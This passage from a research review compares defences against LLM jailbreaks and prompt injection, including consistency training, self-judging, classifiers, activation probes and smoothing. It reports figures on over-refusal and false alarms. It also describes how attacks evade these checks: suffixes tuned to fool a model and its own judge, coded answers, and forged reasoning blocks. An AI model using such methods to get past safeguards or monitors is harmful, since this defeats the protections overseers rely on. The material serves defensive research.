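| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 2.0% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 98.1% |

The same attacker succeeded on at least 90% of tasks against every undefended model. On Gemma, both methods blocked nearly all the fixed attacks but almost none of the adaptive ones. A second table in the paper gives slightly different figures for two models (100% for both defences on Gemma and 41.7% for BCT on Phi-4-reasoning), but the pattern is the same.

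ACT left four of the five models less vulnerable than BCT did. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, a lower attack success rate did not make the model more useful under attack. Shah and colleagues also measured the share of tasks on which the model completed the user's request and ignored the hidden instruction at least once in eight attempts. This share was 68.5% with BCT and 39.8% with either ACT or no defence.

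After ACT, all eight suffixes failed on 63.0% of tasks, so on at least 23% of tasks the model resisted every suffix but never did what the user wanted. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the model's work.

On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT gave the lower attack success rate, but it reduced accuracy on a separate set of unattacked tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%. Other settings preserved more accuracy but weakened the defence against adaptive attacks.

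The training data may explain why injection was harder to stop than jailbreaks. Most of the training injections just inserted another instruction, and a tenth also forged a finished answer to the user's task. The injection attacker started from 16 hand-written examples that used a wider range of tricks, such as false system messages. The jailbreak attacker started from the same style of rewriting that the defended models had trained on. This fits the idea that consistency training protects mainly against disguises similar to those used in training. But the injection attacker also had about ten times as many practice attempts, and its goal of making a model write one harmless word may be easier than making it give dangerous instructions.

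### How strong the trained attackers were

Some results suggest that these attackers missed weaknesses that simpler attacks had already found. Against BCT on Qwen3-1.7B, one ready-made jailbreak per request had succeeded 51% of the time, but the trained attacker broke only 31% of new requests with 40 attempts at each. Fixed injections also succeeded slightly more often than adaptive ones against ACT on GPT-OSS-20B. Athalye and colleagues listed a weak attack beating a strong one among their warning signs for image classifiers.

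The way the attackers learn could be one cause. In each group of eight sessions, the training signal for a session with reward r is

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes a session's prompts more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. The judge in the OPCT tests gives every refusal a score of 0. If the model refuses in all eight sessions, the rewards are identical, and the attacker cannot learn which prompts came closest to working. An attacker that starts out failing may therefore never improve, just as a gradient attack can get stuck when gradient masking makes the loss flat. Shah and colleagues used a judge that gives continuous scores, so two refusals can get different rewards, but the difference may reveal little about which prompt was closer to success.

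Nasr and colleagues avoided much of this problem when they attacked circuit breakers. They scored each attempt partly by how probable the harmful answer was under the defended model, so the attacker could learn from near misses even when the model refused. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, but it would be straightforward to test on open models trained with ACT or OPCT.

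The attackers also had much in common with the training data. Qwen2.5-7B wrote OPCT's additional training jailbreaks from the same instructions and examples that the attacker later received. The attacker was a further-trained version of the same model, and its starting examples came from the defender's training set. Reinforcement learning can move the attacker away from this style, but it penalises large departures from the original model. Testing an attacker that starts from ciphers, foreign languages or long conversations would give better evidence of how the defender handles unfamiliar disguises.

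The OPCT paper used little compute to train its attackers by the standards of computer security. Its nine attackers took five hours each on one H200 processor, or about 45 hours in total. Nasr and colleagues write that nobody should consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Their attacker could also read a description of the defence, while the smaller OPCT attackers had to discover weaknesses from the scores.

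Neither paper gave attackers access to gradients or included a competition for human attackers. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks may get past both ACT and BCT. GCG would be an obvious test because the jailbreak training data did not include text suffixes. Results from the models Nasr and colleagues tested suggest that human attackers would find more failures too.

A model that blocks every attack in these tests could still fail against an attacker who makes more attempts. None of the 3,400 attempts on new requests succeeded against ACT on Qwen3-8B. If the attempts were independent, this would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.09% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 attempts at a single request would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker revised its prompts within each session, so the attempts weren't independent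 and the uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests.

### Tests of related methods

No independent team appears to have published an adaptive attack on models trained with BCT, ACT or OPCT. Gautam and colleagues ran the most extensive later tests of BCT and ACT, but they used fixed attacks. Their prefilling test, for example, used 23 answer openings for each harmful request, prepared with a Gemma model whose refusals had been removed. BCT made these openings completely ineffective, but an attacker who revised them after each refusal might have found some that worked.

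The nearest evidence about OPCT comes from tests of a related method, OPSA, in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). Both methods are forms of on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model scores the model's answers using extra information, such as the clean prompt in OPCT.

The OPSA experiments used 159 HarmBench requests and several kinds of attack, including hand-written templates, persuasive rewriting, prefilling, and a search in which an attacking model revises its prompts using a judge's feedback. OPSA helped most clearly against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few tokens of the answer. Against the search, it made Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model more robust but made three other models, including Qwen3-8B, less robust.

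This gives reason for caution about OPCT but doesn't test it directly, because OPSA gives the scoring copy different information. It shows that training on fresh answers doesn't by itself guarantee resistance to an attacker who revises its prompts.

Researchers have also started using self-distillation against prompt injection. In *Erase the Injected Region* (2026), the scoring copy receives an image or other media file with the hidden instruction erased, while the model in training receives the original. The paper also describes SecOPD, a method by Peng and colleagues that applies token-by-token scoring to adaptive injections in text. These methods could add evidence about OPCT's general approach, but they don't test its resistance to jailbreaks.

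### Comparisons with adversarial training

No published study appears to compare BCT, ACT or OPCT with an adversarially trained model under the same jailbreak attacker and attack budget. Irpan and colleagues only describe latent adversarial training and circuit breakers alongside their own methods, and OPCT's developers compared it only with BCT and similar fine-tuning. It is therefore unknown whether consistency training matches adversarial training against an adaptive attacker.

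Shah and colleagues compared their models with two other prompt injection defences on Qwen3-8B. SecAlign, the method behind MetaSecAlign, uses preference training to teach the model to prefer answering the user's task over answering a hidden instruction. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove hidden instructions before the target model reads the text. The table gives MMLU accuracy and attack success rates on three benchmarks of fixed attacks.

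| Defence | Open-Prompt-Injection | AlpacaFarm | SEP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 80.4% |
| ACT | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 76.8% |
| BCT | 0.4% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 78.9% |
| SecAlign | 21.1% | 56.5% | 49.9% | 75.6% |
| PromptArmor | 31.0% | 50.2% | 51.8% | 80.6% |

ACT and BCT did far better, but the test disadvantaged both methods they were compared with. SecAlign's developers designed it for models that don't write out their reasoning and left reasoning models to future work. Shah and colleagues also trained it without the harmless examples they used for ACT and BCT. They put the comparison in an appendix because they considered it unfair to SecAlign.

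PromptArmor had to use Qwen3-8B to find the hidden instructions, and the PromptArmor paper reports better results with stronger models. Qwen3-8B flagged only 21% to 32% of the attacks and almost never quoted the hidden text accurately enough for the software to remove it. The table counts every flagged attack as blocked, which favors PromptArmor.

Neither SecAlign nor PromptArmor runs an attack loop during training, so this comparison can't show whether consistency training is a good substitute for one. The results for ACT and BCT on fixed attacks are also weak evidence of how they would perform against adaptive ones. BCT's 2.5% on AlpacaFarm was measured on the same model and benchmark where the trained attacker later succeeded 94.4% of the time.

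*Adversarial Self-Distillation* comes closest to comparing OPCT with adversarial training for jailbreaks, but it combines the two. Its method, ASD, generates new attacks against the current model in every training round. The model then answers the attacked prompts, and a copy that sees the clean prompts scores its answers, much as in OPCT. The main differences from OPCT are:

- The attacks change as the model changes, and the scoring copy also updates after each round.
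- Training uses only the answers to attacked prompts that a judge considers harmful, so it concentrates on the model's current failures.
- The scoring copy may receive an extra instruction that the request is harmful and that it must refuse.
- The model also trains on its own answers to harmless prompts, to keep its normal behaviour from changing.

The paper compares ASD with distributional adversarial training (DAT), which Hu and colleagues developed to cover a wider range of prompts. On both models tested, at least one of several attacks succeeded on a smaller share of requests with ASD than with DAT. ASD reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions only slightly, but it still caused over-refusal.

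ASD was also better than DAT at getting the model to recover after it had started to comply. The researchers forced each trained version of Qwen2.5-14B to begin with the first few tokens of each of 59 compliant answers, then sampled eight continuations. The ASD model refused or changed the subject more often than the DAT model at every opening length they tested.

This suggests that scoring a model's own answers can be a better way to learn from attacks than training on fixed refusals. However, DAT and ASD also generate their attacks differently, which could explain some of the improvement. Both methods also run attacks throughout training, so the comparison can't show how robust a model would be if ASD used a fixed set of jailbreaks, as OPCT does.

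Running attacks during training doesn't guarantee robustness either, since the DARWIN attacker got past the safeguards of chatbots trained that way. Only a direct comparison could show which approach works better. Researchers could train copies of Qwen3-8B with CAT, MixAT, ACT and OPCT, adjust each to refuse the same share of harmless requests, and run the same attackers against all four. This would take little computing time or money. In the OPCT experiments, attacking one model took about five hours of attacker training and one hour of testing on a single processor. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with CAT costs an estimated $20.

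## Checks the model makes on itself at answer time

BCT, ACT and OPCT change a model's weights. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and check each request or answer before the user sees a reply. The check can use the model itself, a separate classifier, or a small probe that reads the model's activations. None of these checks requires running attacks during training, and some need no training, but all of them add computation to every answer.

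### Asking the model whether a text is harmful

The simplest check is to ask the model whether its answer is harmful. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) put this question and the finished answer into a new prompt for a second copy of the same model, which output yes or no. They blocked the answer if the output was yes. This adds one pass over the answer and a few tokens of output.

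The test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. Both models caught 98% of their own harmful answers. When the question of whether an answer was harmful came before the answer, Llama 2 also flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including one about opening a spreadsheet. Putting the question after the answer cut this to 9%.

The test was easy in some respects. Phute and colleagues hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, and they did not test GCG because they could not get it to work.

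Judging whether an answer is harmful may be easier than resisting a jailbreak. A jailbreak can exploit a model's tendency to continue an answer that has begun to comply, whereas a model acting as a judge starts afresh and only classifies the text. A disguised request also succeeds only if the answer contains useful harmful information, which may be easy to recognise even if the request looked innocent.

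### Judging the request, the answer or both

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, compared three versions of the check:

| What the judge reads | Extra computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Least, and a blocked request needs no answer | The attacker writes the text that the judge reads |
| Answer | More, because the model writes answers that the system then discards | The judge may miss a coded answer without seeing the request |
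| Both | Most | The attacker's text still reaches the judge |

The test used 100 harmful requests with GCG suffixes and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, when there was no judge. Using Vicuna as its own judge cut that to at most 3% in all three versions. Commercial moderation services did much worse, letting through 56% to 86% of the attacks when they read only the answers.

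Brown and colleagues conclude that a suffix can break a model's refusals without damaging its ability to recognise harm. Their tests on harmless requests weaken this conclusion for judges that are given the request. Vicuna flagged only 2% of ordinary harmless requests, but 91% when they ended with the string of punctuation that GCG starts from, and all of them when they ended with a fully trained suffix. Vicuna may therefore have caught many attacks because the suffix looked strange, and that would not help it catch a readable jailbreak.

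### Attacking the model and its judge together

The main objection to self-evaluation is that a judge with the same weights may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. An attack succeeds with probability

P(model complies) × P(judge misses the harm | model complies)

Suppose a model complies with 20% of jailbreaks and its judge misses 5% of all jailbreaks. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 1% of jailbreaks succeed. If the model complies with every jailbreak the judge misses, 5% succeed.

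Phute and colleagues' results contain a small test of this. Each model missed one of its own 50 harmful answers and none of the other model's, a difference that could easily be chance. Using another model as judge also produced false alarms, with Llama 2 flagging 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers.

An attacker can also target the judge. Brown and colleagues trained suffixes to make the model comply and the judge label the text safe. One version reduced αL_G + βL_E, where L_G and L_E measure failure to fool the model and the judge, respectively, and α and β weight the two terms. Other versions alternated between the two goals or gave each goal half of the suffix. When the judge read only the answer, the attack had the model copy into its reply a string designed to fool the judge.

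The table shows the most successful of these attacks for each version, with Vicuna as both model and judge.

| What the judge reads | Ordinary attack gets past both | Combined attack: model complies | Combined attack gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0% | 61% | 59% |
| Answer | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Both | 3% | 57% | 49% |

Brown and colleagues point out that even a 67% attack success rate is lower than the 95% for a model without a judge. But the judge itself stopped few of these attacks, and none when it read only the answer. Most of the improvement came from the attack having to fool the judge as well, which made it worse at getting the model to comply. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on their defence are possible.

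Using a different judge helped in the same experiments. When GPT-4 read both the request and Vicuna's answer, the combined attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time. However, the researchers apparently reused suffixes they had trained against Vicuna, so the result shows that the attack transferred poorly but doesn't show whether GPT-4 would resist an attack designed for it. A separate judge can still fail. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against most of the filter models they targeted.

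### Reading the probabilities of a grade

A yes-or-no reply discards information about how uncertain the model was. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model grade each request, reads the probability of every possible grade without generating any text, and outputs a single score. The only input is the request, and by default the model that would answer it also grades it.

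SelfGrader uses two prompts. One asks how malicious the request is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other asks how harmless it is. For each prompt, the method multiplies every grade by its probability and adds up the results, after dropping the least likely grades. If the average grades are m for malice and h for harmlessness, the final score is

s = ½m + ½(100 − h)

and the system blocks the request if s is above 50. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen computer process. The word "kill" might push m up to 60, but if h is 90, the score is 30 + 5 = 35, and the request goes through.

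Both prompts contain example requests with grades, which show the model what the scale means. The researchers generated the examples with GPT-5 and checked them by hand. Tests on Llama 3 8B show how much each part matters:

| Version | Jailbreaks that pass the check | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| No example grades | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Malice grade only | 1.2% | 29.3% |
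| Harmlessness grade only | 48.5% | 0.2% |

A developer can also use the examples to change the policy without training. When Zhang and colleagues added examples that treated medical questions as forbidden, the share of questions blocked in a medical test rose from 0.4% to 94.3%, while blocking of ordinary requests barely changed.

They also prove a limit on how far the score can be from an ideal safety score. The limit includes an error term for how imperfectly the model follows the examples, multiplied by 100 on this scale. An attacker would try to increase that error, so the proof gives little protection against attacks.

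SelfGrader's check took 0.77 seconds per request on Llama 3 8B, close to the 0.86 seconds the model took to reply without a defence. On Qwen2.5 7B, the check took 1.33 seconds and the reply took 5.29 seconds. SelfGrader worked less well on Vicuna 13B, where 18.5% of all jailbreaks and 55.2% of hand-written ones passed the check. A self-check depends on the model's judgment, which may be poor in an older or weaker model.

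Zhang and colleagues ran three attacks that revise their prompts using feedback from the defended Llama model. On average, the attacks succeeded 51.3% of the time without a defence and 2.7% with SelfGrader. TAP, which writes readable prompts, got 20% of them past the grader, but the model refused most of those, so only 6% succeeded overall.

A further test searched for suffixes that would fool the grader, and none of the resulting prompts passed. But the search only tried to make the grade "0" more likely. A 0 makes a request look safe when the grade is for malice but dangerous when it is for harmlessness, so a suffix that forced both grades to 0 would give a score of 50, exactly at the threshold. An attacker who knew the scoring rule would search for a suffix that lowered the score s itself, which this experiment did not test.

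### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

A small false-positive rate can still produce many wrong refusals, because most people's requests are harmless. If a share π of requests is harmful, and a check blocks a share t of harmful requests and f of harmless ones, the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

SelfGrader's averages on Llama 3 8B give t = 97.5% and f = 1.92%. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests:

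- 100 are harmful, and the check blocks about 97 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the check blocks about 19,200 of them.

Only about one in 200 blocked requests is harmful. Raising t to 100% would hardly change this, because it would add only three correct refusals.

The real number of false alarms depends on what people ask. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SelfGrader blocked none of the maths and programming problems, 1.36% of general instructions, and 6.3% of harmless requests chosen to look harmful. Even at 1.36%, it would wrongly block about 13,600 requests in this example.

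One solution is to select suspicious requests with a sensitive check that takes little computation, then use a more accurate check to decide which of them to block. A false alarm in the first check then uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to guard its models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers as the model writes them. If the answer classifier's score passes a threshold at any token, the system stops the answer.

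These classifiers are separate models, so the chatbot they guard does not judge itself. Their training begins with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model without safety training uses the list to write requests and answers, and other steps translate and paraphrase them or turn them into jailbreaks. Language models also generate new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The chatbot's weights stay the same, but the classifiers train on offline attack data.

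Sharma and colleagues compared trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as the judge. They tried prompts with no examples, with 32 examples, and with instructions to reason step by step. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the prompted versions, caused fewer additional refusals and took less computation. This is evidence that training a judge can be worth the effort even when the model could judge for itself.

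The system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in a test using types of jailbreak left out of its training, while the chatbot alone blocked 14%. It refused an additional 0.38% of real user traffic and used 23.7% more computation to answer.

People had attacked an earlier prototype, not this version. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No report answered all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it would have been impractical to use.

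### Adding a probe of the model's activations

Attackers later got around the pair of classifiers by spreading a harmful request across an innocent-looking text, or by having the model answer in a code that meant nothing without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This made attacks harder but took 50% more computation than the pair, so they added a smaller classifier that screens exchanges first and passes the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

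Their final system replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the activations of the guarded model. At token t, the probe computes

p_t = σ(w·a_t + b)

where a_t contains the activations from every layer, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost nothing. In an example with the open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

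Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to classify the text at every token. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those beginnings too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score before the sigmoid σ converts it to a probability. Positions with low scores then have little effect on the loss, while a high score in a harmless exchange has a large effect.

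The probe uses the model's own internal signals, but the developer's synthetic data determines what counts as harmful. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The table compares the successive systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

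| System | Computation, relative to the original pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system refuses about 500 requests in a million. If 100 of those million requests were harmful and the system caught 95 of them, the other 405 or so refusals would be of harmless requests, compared with 19,200 in the SelfGrader example. This isn't a direct comparison of the two methods, because the traffic differs and Anthropic's classifiers cover only weapons topics here, while SelfGrader is meant to catch every kind of harmful request.

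The saving in computation is clear, but there is only weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the previous one. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, that many attempts would yield 1.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 48% chance of finding at most one.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. Participants had not found one for the previous system either, but outside experts later broke it with universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. A paid competition can therefore miss attacks that more determined experts would find.

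The probe results also partly address the worry about shared errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores were less closely related to the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were to each other. The probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues did not measure whether the probe fails on the same prompts as the guarded model's own refusals, so the shared-weights objection remains open for a probe used alone.

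### Voting over altered copies

GCG's suffixes are fragile, and a few typing errors often stop them from working. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, turned this into a defence that adapts randomised smoothing from image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a share q of the characters in each.
2. Generate an answer to every copy.
3. Have a judge decide whether each answer is harmful.
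4. If more than half are harmful, return one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, return one of the others.

The method needs no training, but it generates N answers instead of one and depends on the judge in step 3.

Robey and colleagues derived a formula for its success under a simplifying assumption: a suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. If α is the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the defence succeeds with probability

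Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t)

where the sum runs from t = N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

Suppose a prompt has 100 characters, half of them in the suffix, and the defence replaces ten at random. If the suffix fails after four changes, one altered copy stops the attack about 84% of the time (α). A vote over five copies stops it about 97% of the time, and a vote over nine copies about 99%.

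If α, the chance that one altered copy stops the attack, is below one half, voting works less well than using a single copy. A readable jailbreak may survive ten typing errors because the model can still understand it. If α is 40%, a vote over five copies stops the attack 32% of the time, and a vote over nine stops it 27% of the time. The formula therefore gives much weaker assurance than the guarantee for images, which doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is.

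In Robey and colleagues' tests, changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce GCG's success rate to below 1%. They also report that SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's success rate and resisted versions of GCG adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues did not include SmoothLLM among the twelve defences they attacked, so their results do not show how it would fare against their stronger attackers, who could look for wording that still works after random changes.

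A follow-up, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), replaces the random characters with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning. This could disrupt readable jailbreaks as well as suffixes, but a rewrite may also keep the framing that hides a harmful request. *Chain-of-Thought Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models*, by Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, tested a simpler defence that paraphrases each prompt once, without voting. With this defence, the share of unsafe answers to a fixed set of jailbreaks rose slightly, from 6.3% to 7.4% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 12.3% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

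### Imagining attacks before answering

Rashid and colleagues' own method, Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation (ASE), was published in 2026 and uses no separate judge. It first prompts the model to describe three ways the request could be part of an attack, then to propose a defence against each, and finally to write an answer that takes this analysis into account. The user sees only the answer. Answer-Then-Check and deliberative alignment train a model to do comparable reasoning without these extra prompts.

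The table gives results on fixed jailbreaks. An outright refusal is a single sentence without an explanation.

| Model | Unsafe answers: before → after ASE | Outright refusals: before → after ASE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.3% → 0.7% | 88.3% → 10.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4% → 3.2% | 23.2% → 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.5% → 6.0% | 13.5% → 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.5% → 2.2% | 71.4% → 4.0% |

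Outright refusals fell, but this does not show that ASE reduces over-refusal, because these prompts were jailbreaks and a longer reply that politely declines counts as a safe answer. The models scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher on MMLU, perhaps because they reasoned more before answering, but that test does not measure over-refusal.

ASE makes the model write two extra texts for every request, even harmless ones, though a shorter version combines the two texts into one. It also depends on how well the model can predict how a request could be misused. On the smaller Mistral 7B, ASE cut unsafe answers from 61.8% to 9.9%, but that still left it more vulnerable than any of the four larger models.

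Rashid and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about ASE cannot remove its reasoning steps, whereas an attacker can tell a model to ignore a safety instruction. But the attacker's text stays in the model's context at every step, so the attacker could try to steer the imagined scenarios towards harmless ones, and fixed jailbreaks do not test this.

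## Training the model to check its answer before giving it

ASE requires the developer to send extra prompts with every request. A developer can instead train the model to run the check itself while it answers. In Answer-Then-Check, the model drafts an answer in its hidden reasoning and judges the draft. In deliberative alignment, the model reasons about a written safety policy before answering. In backtracking, it abandons an unsafe answer it has already begun.

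### Drafting an answer and judging it

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, designed Answer-Then-Check on the theory that a disguise can hide what a request is for, but an attempt to answer it usually reveals the purpose. The trained model writes three things in order:

1. A summary, one to five sentences long, of the answer it would give, even if that answer is harmful.
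2. An analysis of whether the summary breaks a safety policy.
3. The full answer if the analysis finds no violation, or otherwise a refusal.

The user sees only the third part. The model writes the full answer after the check, and nothing checks that answer. An attacker could therefore look for requests whose summary sounds innocent but whose full answer is harmful.

Most chat models refuse to write harmful drafts, so Cao and colleagues used an uncensored model for the training data. A second model condensed each draft into a summary, and a third wrote the safety analysis after reading the relevant policy. The finished dataset has 80,426 examples:

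| Request | Plain | Disguised as a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12,412 | 22,763 |
| Harmless | 16,179 | 29,072 |

Nearly two-thirds of Answer-Then-Check's training examples are jailbreaks or harmless imitations of them. Most come from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Cao and colleagues generated the rest with PAIR, persuasive rewriting (PAP), and GPTFuzzer, which mutates hand-written templates. They ran PAIR and GPTFuzzer against Llama 3.1 8B only once, before training, so Answer-Then-Check uses attack data but runs no attacks during training.

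Cao and colleagues fine-tuned one version on the written examples. They trained another by reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with the model writing its own drafts, analyses and answers. For a harmful request, the reward was

0.45 × (draft is safe + answer is safe) + 0.1 × (format is correct)

where each condition counts as 1 or 0. Eight answers per prompt over ten passes come to about 6.4 million answers, so this version needs much more computation to train.

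### Attack success after training

The table gives the success rates of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B across 313 harmful requests, as scored by HarmBench's judge. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training on 262,000 WildJailbreak examples without drafts or checks.

| Attack | Used to make the training data? | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Answer-Then-Check, fine-tuned | Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning |
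|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Yes | 41.9% | 31.0% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| PAP | Yes | 20.8% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 79.9% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| TAP | No | 50.5% | 33.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| ReNeLLM (nested scenarios) | No | 24.0% | 12.1% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | No | 22.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The reinforcement-learning version failed on only one or two requests per attack. However, TAP closely resembles PAIR, so it is a weak test of unfamiliar disguises. Cao and colleagues also ran it with a small search tree to save time.

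The fine-tuned version looks worse under another judge, Llama Guard, with PAIR succeeding 30.4% of the time. Under the same judge, PAIR succeeded 3.2% of the time against the reinforcement-learning version, but Llama Guard had also supplied the safety reward used to train that version.

Reinforcement learning also changed how the defence works. The 2025 preprint of *Reasoned Safety Alignment* scores the safety of the drafts themselves from 0 to 1. The average score over plain requests and three attacks rose from 0.79 in the fine-tuned version to 0.995 after reinforcement learning. The check has little to catch when the model almost never drafts a harmful answer, so most of this version's protection probably comes from recognising the request as harmful.

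### Attacks on the check

PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM revise their prompts against the defended model, but Cao and colleagues did not direct them at the safety analysis. The preprint adds three further attacks on the fine-tuned version:

- GCG succeeded on 2% of 50 requests, down from 42% for the original Qwen2.5 7B. It tried to make the model write "Sure" at the start of its hidden reasoning. It did not try to make the analysis approve a harmful draft.
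- AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, succeeded on 4% of 100 requests under HarmBench's judge and 13% under Llama Guard. It had learned its strategies against another model, with 20 attempts per request to adapt them.
- A forged reasoning block with an empty draft, added to ready-made PAIR prompts, raised their success rate from 10.2% to 21.7%. A developer could block this forgery by rejecting messages that contain the reasoning markers.

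Cao and colleagues also found that the model wrote a harmful draft and then judged it safe on 8.0% of the ready-made PAIR prompts. Of all the PAIR prompts, 10.2% succeeded. If every such misjudgement led to a harmful answer, misjudgements would account for nearly four-fifths of the successful attacks. An attacker who trained against the analysis would be a much harder test than any of these three.

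Cao and colleagues compared Answer-Then-Check with 13 defences, but these included no adversarially trained model and no circuit breakers, so the experiments can't show whether Answer-Then-Check matches either.

### What the draft and the data contribute

Cao and colleagues also trained a model on the same requests to analyse each request directly, without drafting an answer first, in imitation of deliberative alignment. Comparing it with the model that drafts first partly isolates the effect of the draft. As judged by Llama Guard, ready-made PAIR prompts succeeded 64.9% of the time against the original model, 15.3% against the model that analyses the request directly, and 10.2% against the model that drafts first. The draft seems to help, but most of the improvement does not depend on it.

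Screening the original model's answers with a separate model, Llama Guard, worked less well, and 53.7% of the PAIR prompts still succeeded. Llama Guard was also the judge in this test. It rated the answers that got through as safe when they were paired with the jailbreak, but as harmful when they were paired with the plain request. A disguised request can therefore still mislead a model that checks the answer. The Answer-Then-Check model also receives the disguised request, so its training on such requests probably matters as much as the draft.

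Results for Qwen2.5 7B support this. TAP succeeded 52.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on WildJailbreak, 21.1% after Answer-Then-Check training on WildJailbreak requests alone, and 9.9% after the same training on the full dataset. But GPTFuzzer succeeded 0.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 24.9% after Answer-Then-Check training on WildJailbreak requests alone, which contradicts the preprint's statement that Answer-Then-Check did better on every attack.

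The amount of data mattered less. The table shows the Qwen model's average results on plain harmful requests and three fixed attacks after fine-tuning on smaller random samples.

| Training examples | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 93% |
| 100 | 88% | 87% |
| 500 | 89% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 95% |
| 80,426 | 94% | 94% |

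Cao and colleagues conclude that 500 examples can be nearly enough. They did not run PAIR or TAP against the models trained on small samples, so this conclusion applies only to fixed attacks.

### Over-refusal and general ability

The dataset contains many disguised harmless requests, a kind of data that Irpan and colleagues left out of BCT, and over-refusal was mostly low. WJ-Eval contains harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, HumanEval tests programming, and the last three rows give accuracy.

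| Test | Llama: original | Llama: fine-tuned | Llama: reinforcement learning | Qwen: original | Qwen: fine-tuned | Qwen: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest requests answered | 93.6% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 94.4% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| WJ-Eval requests answered | 99.2% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| MATH-500 | 50.6% | 49.0% | 46.2% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| HumanEval | 65.9% | 64.0% | 60.4% | 82.3% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
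| MMLU | 69.1% | 66.3% | 66.2% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 72.3% |

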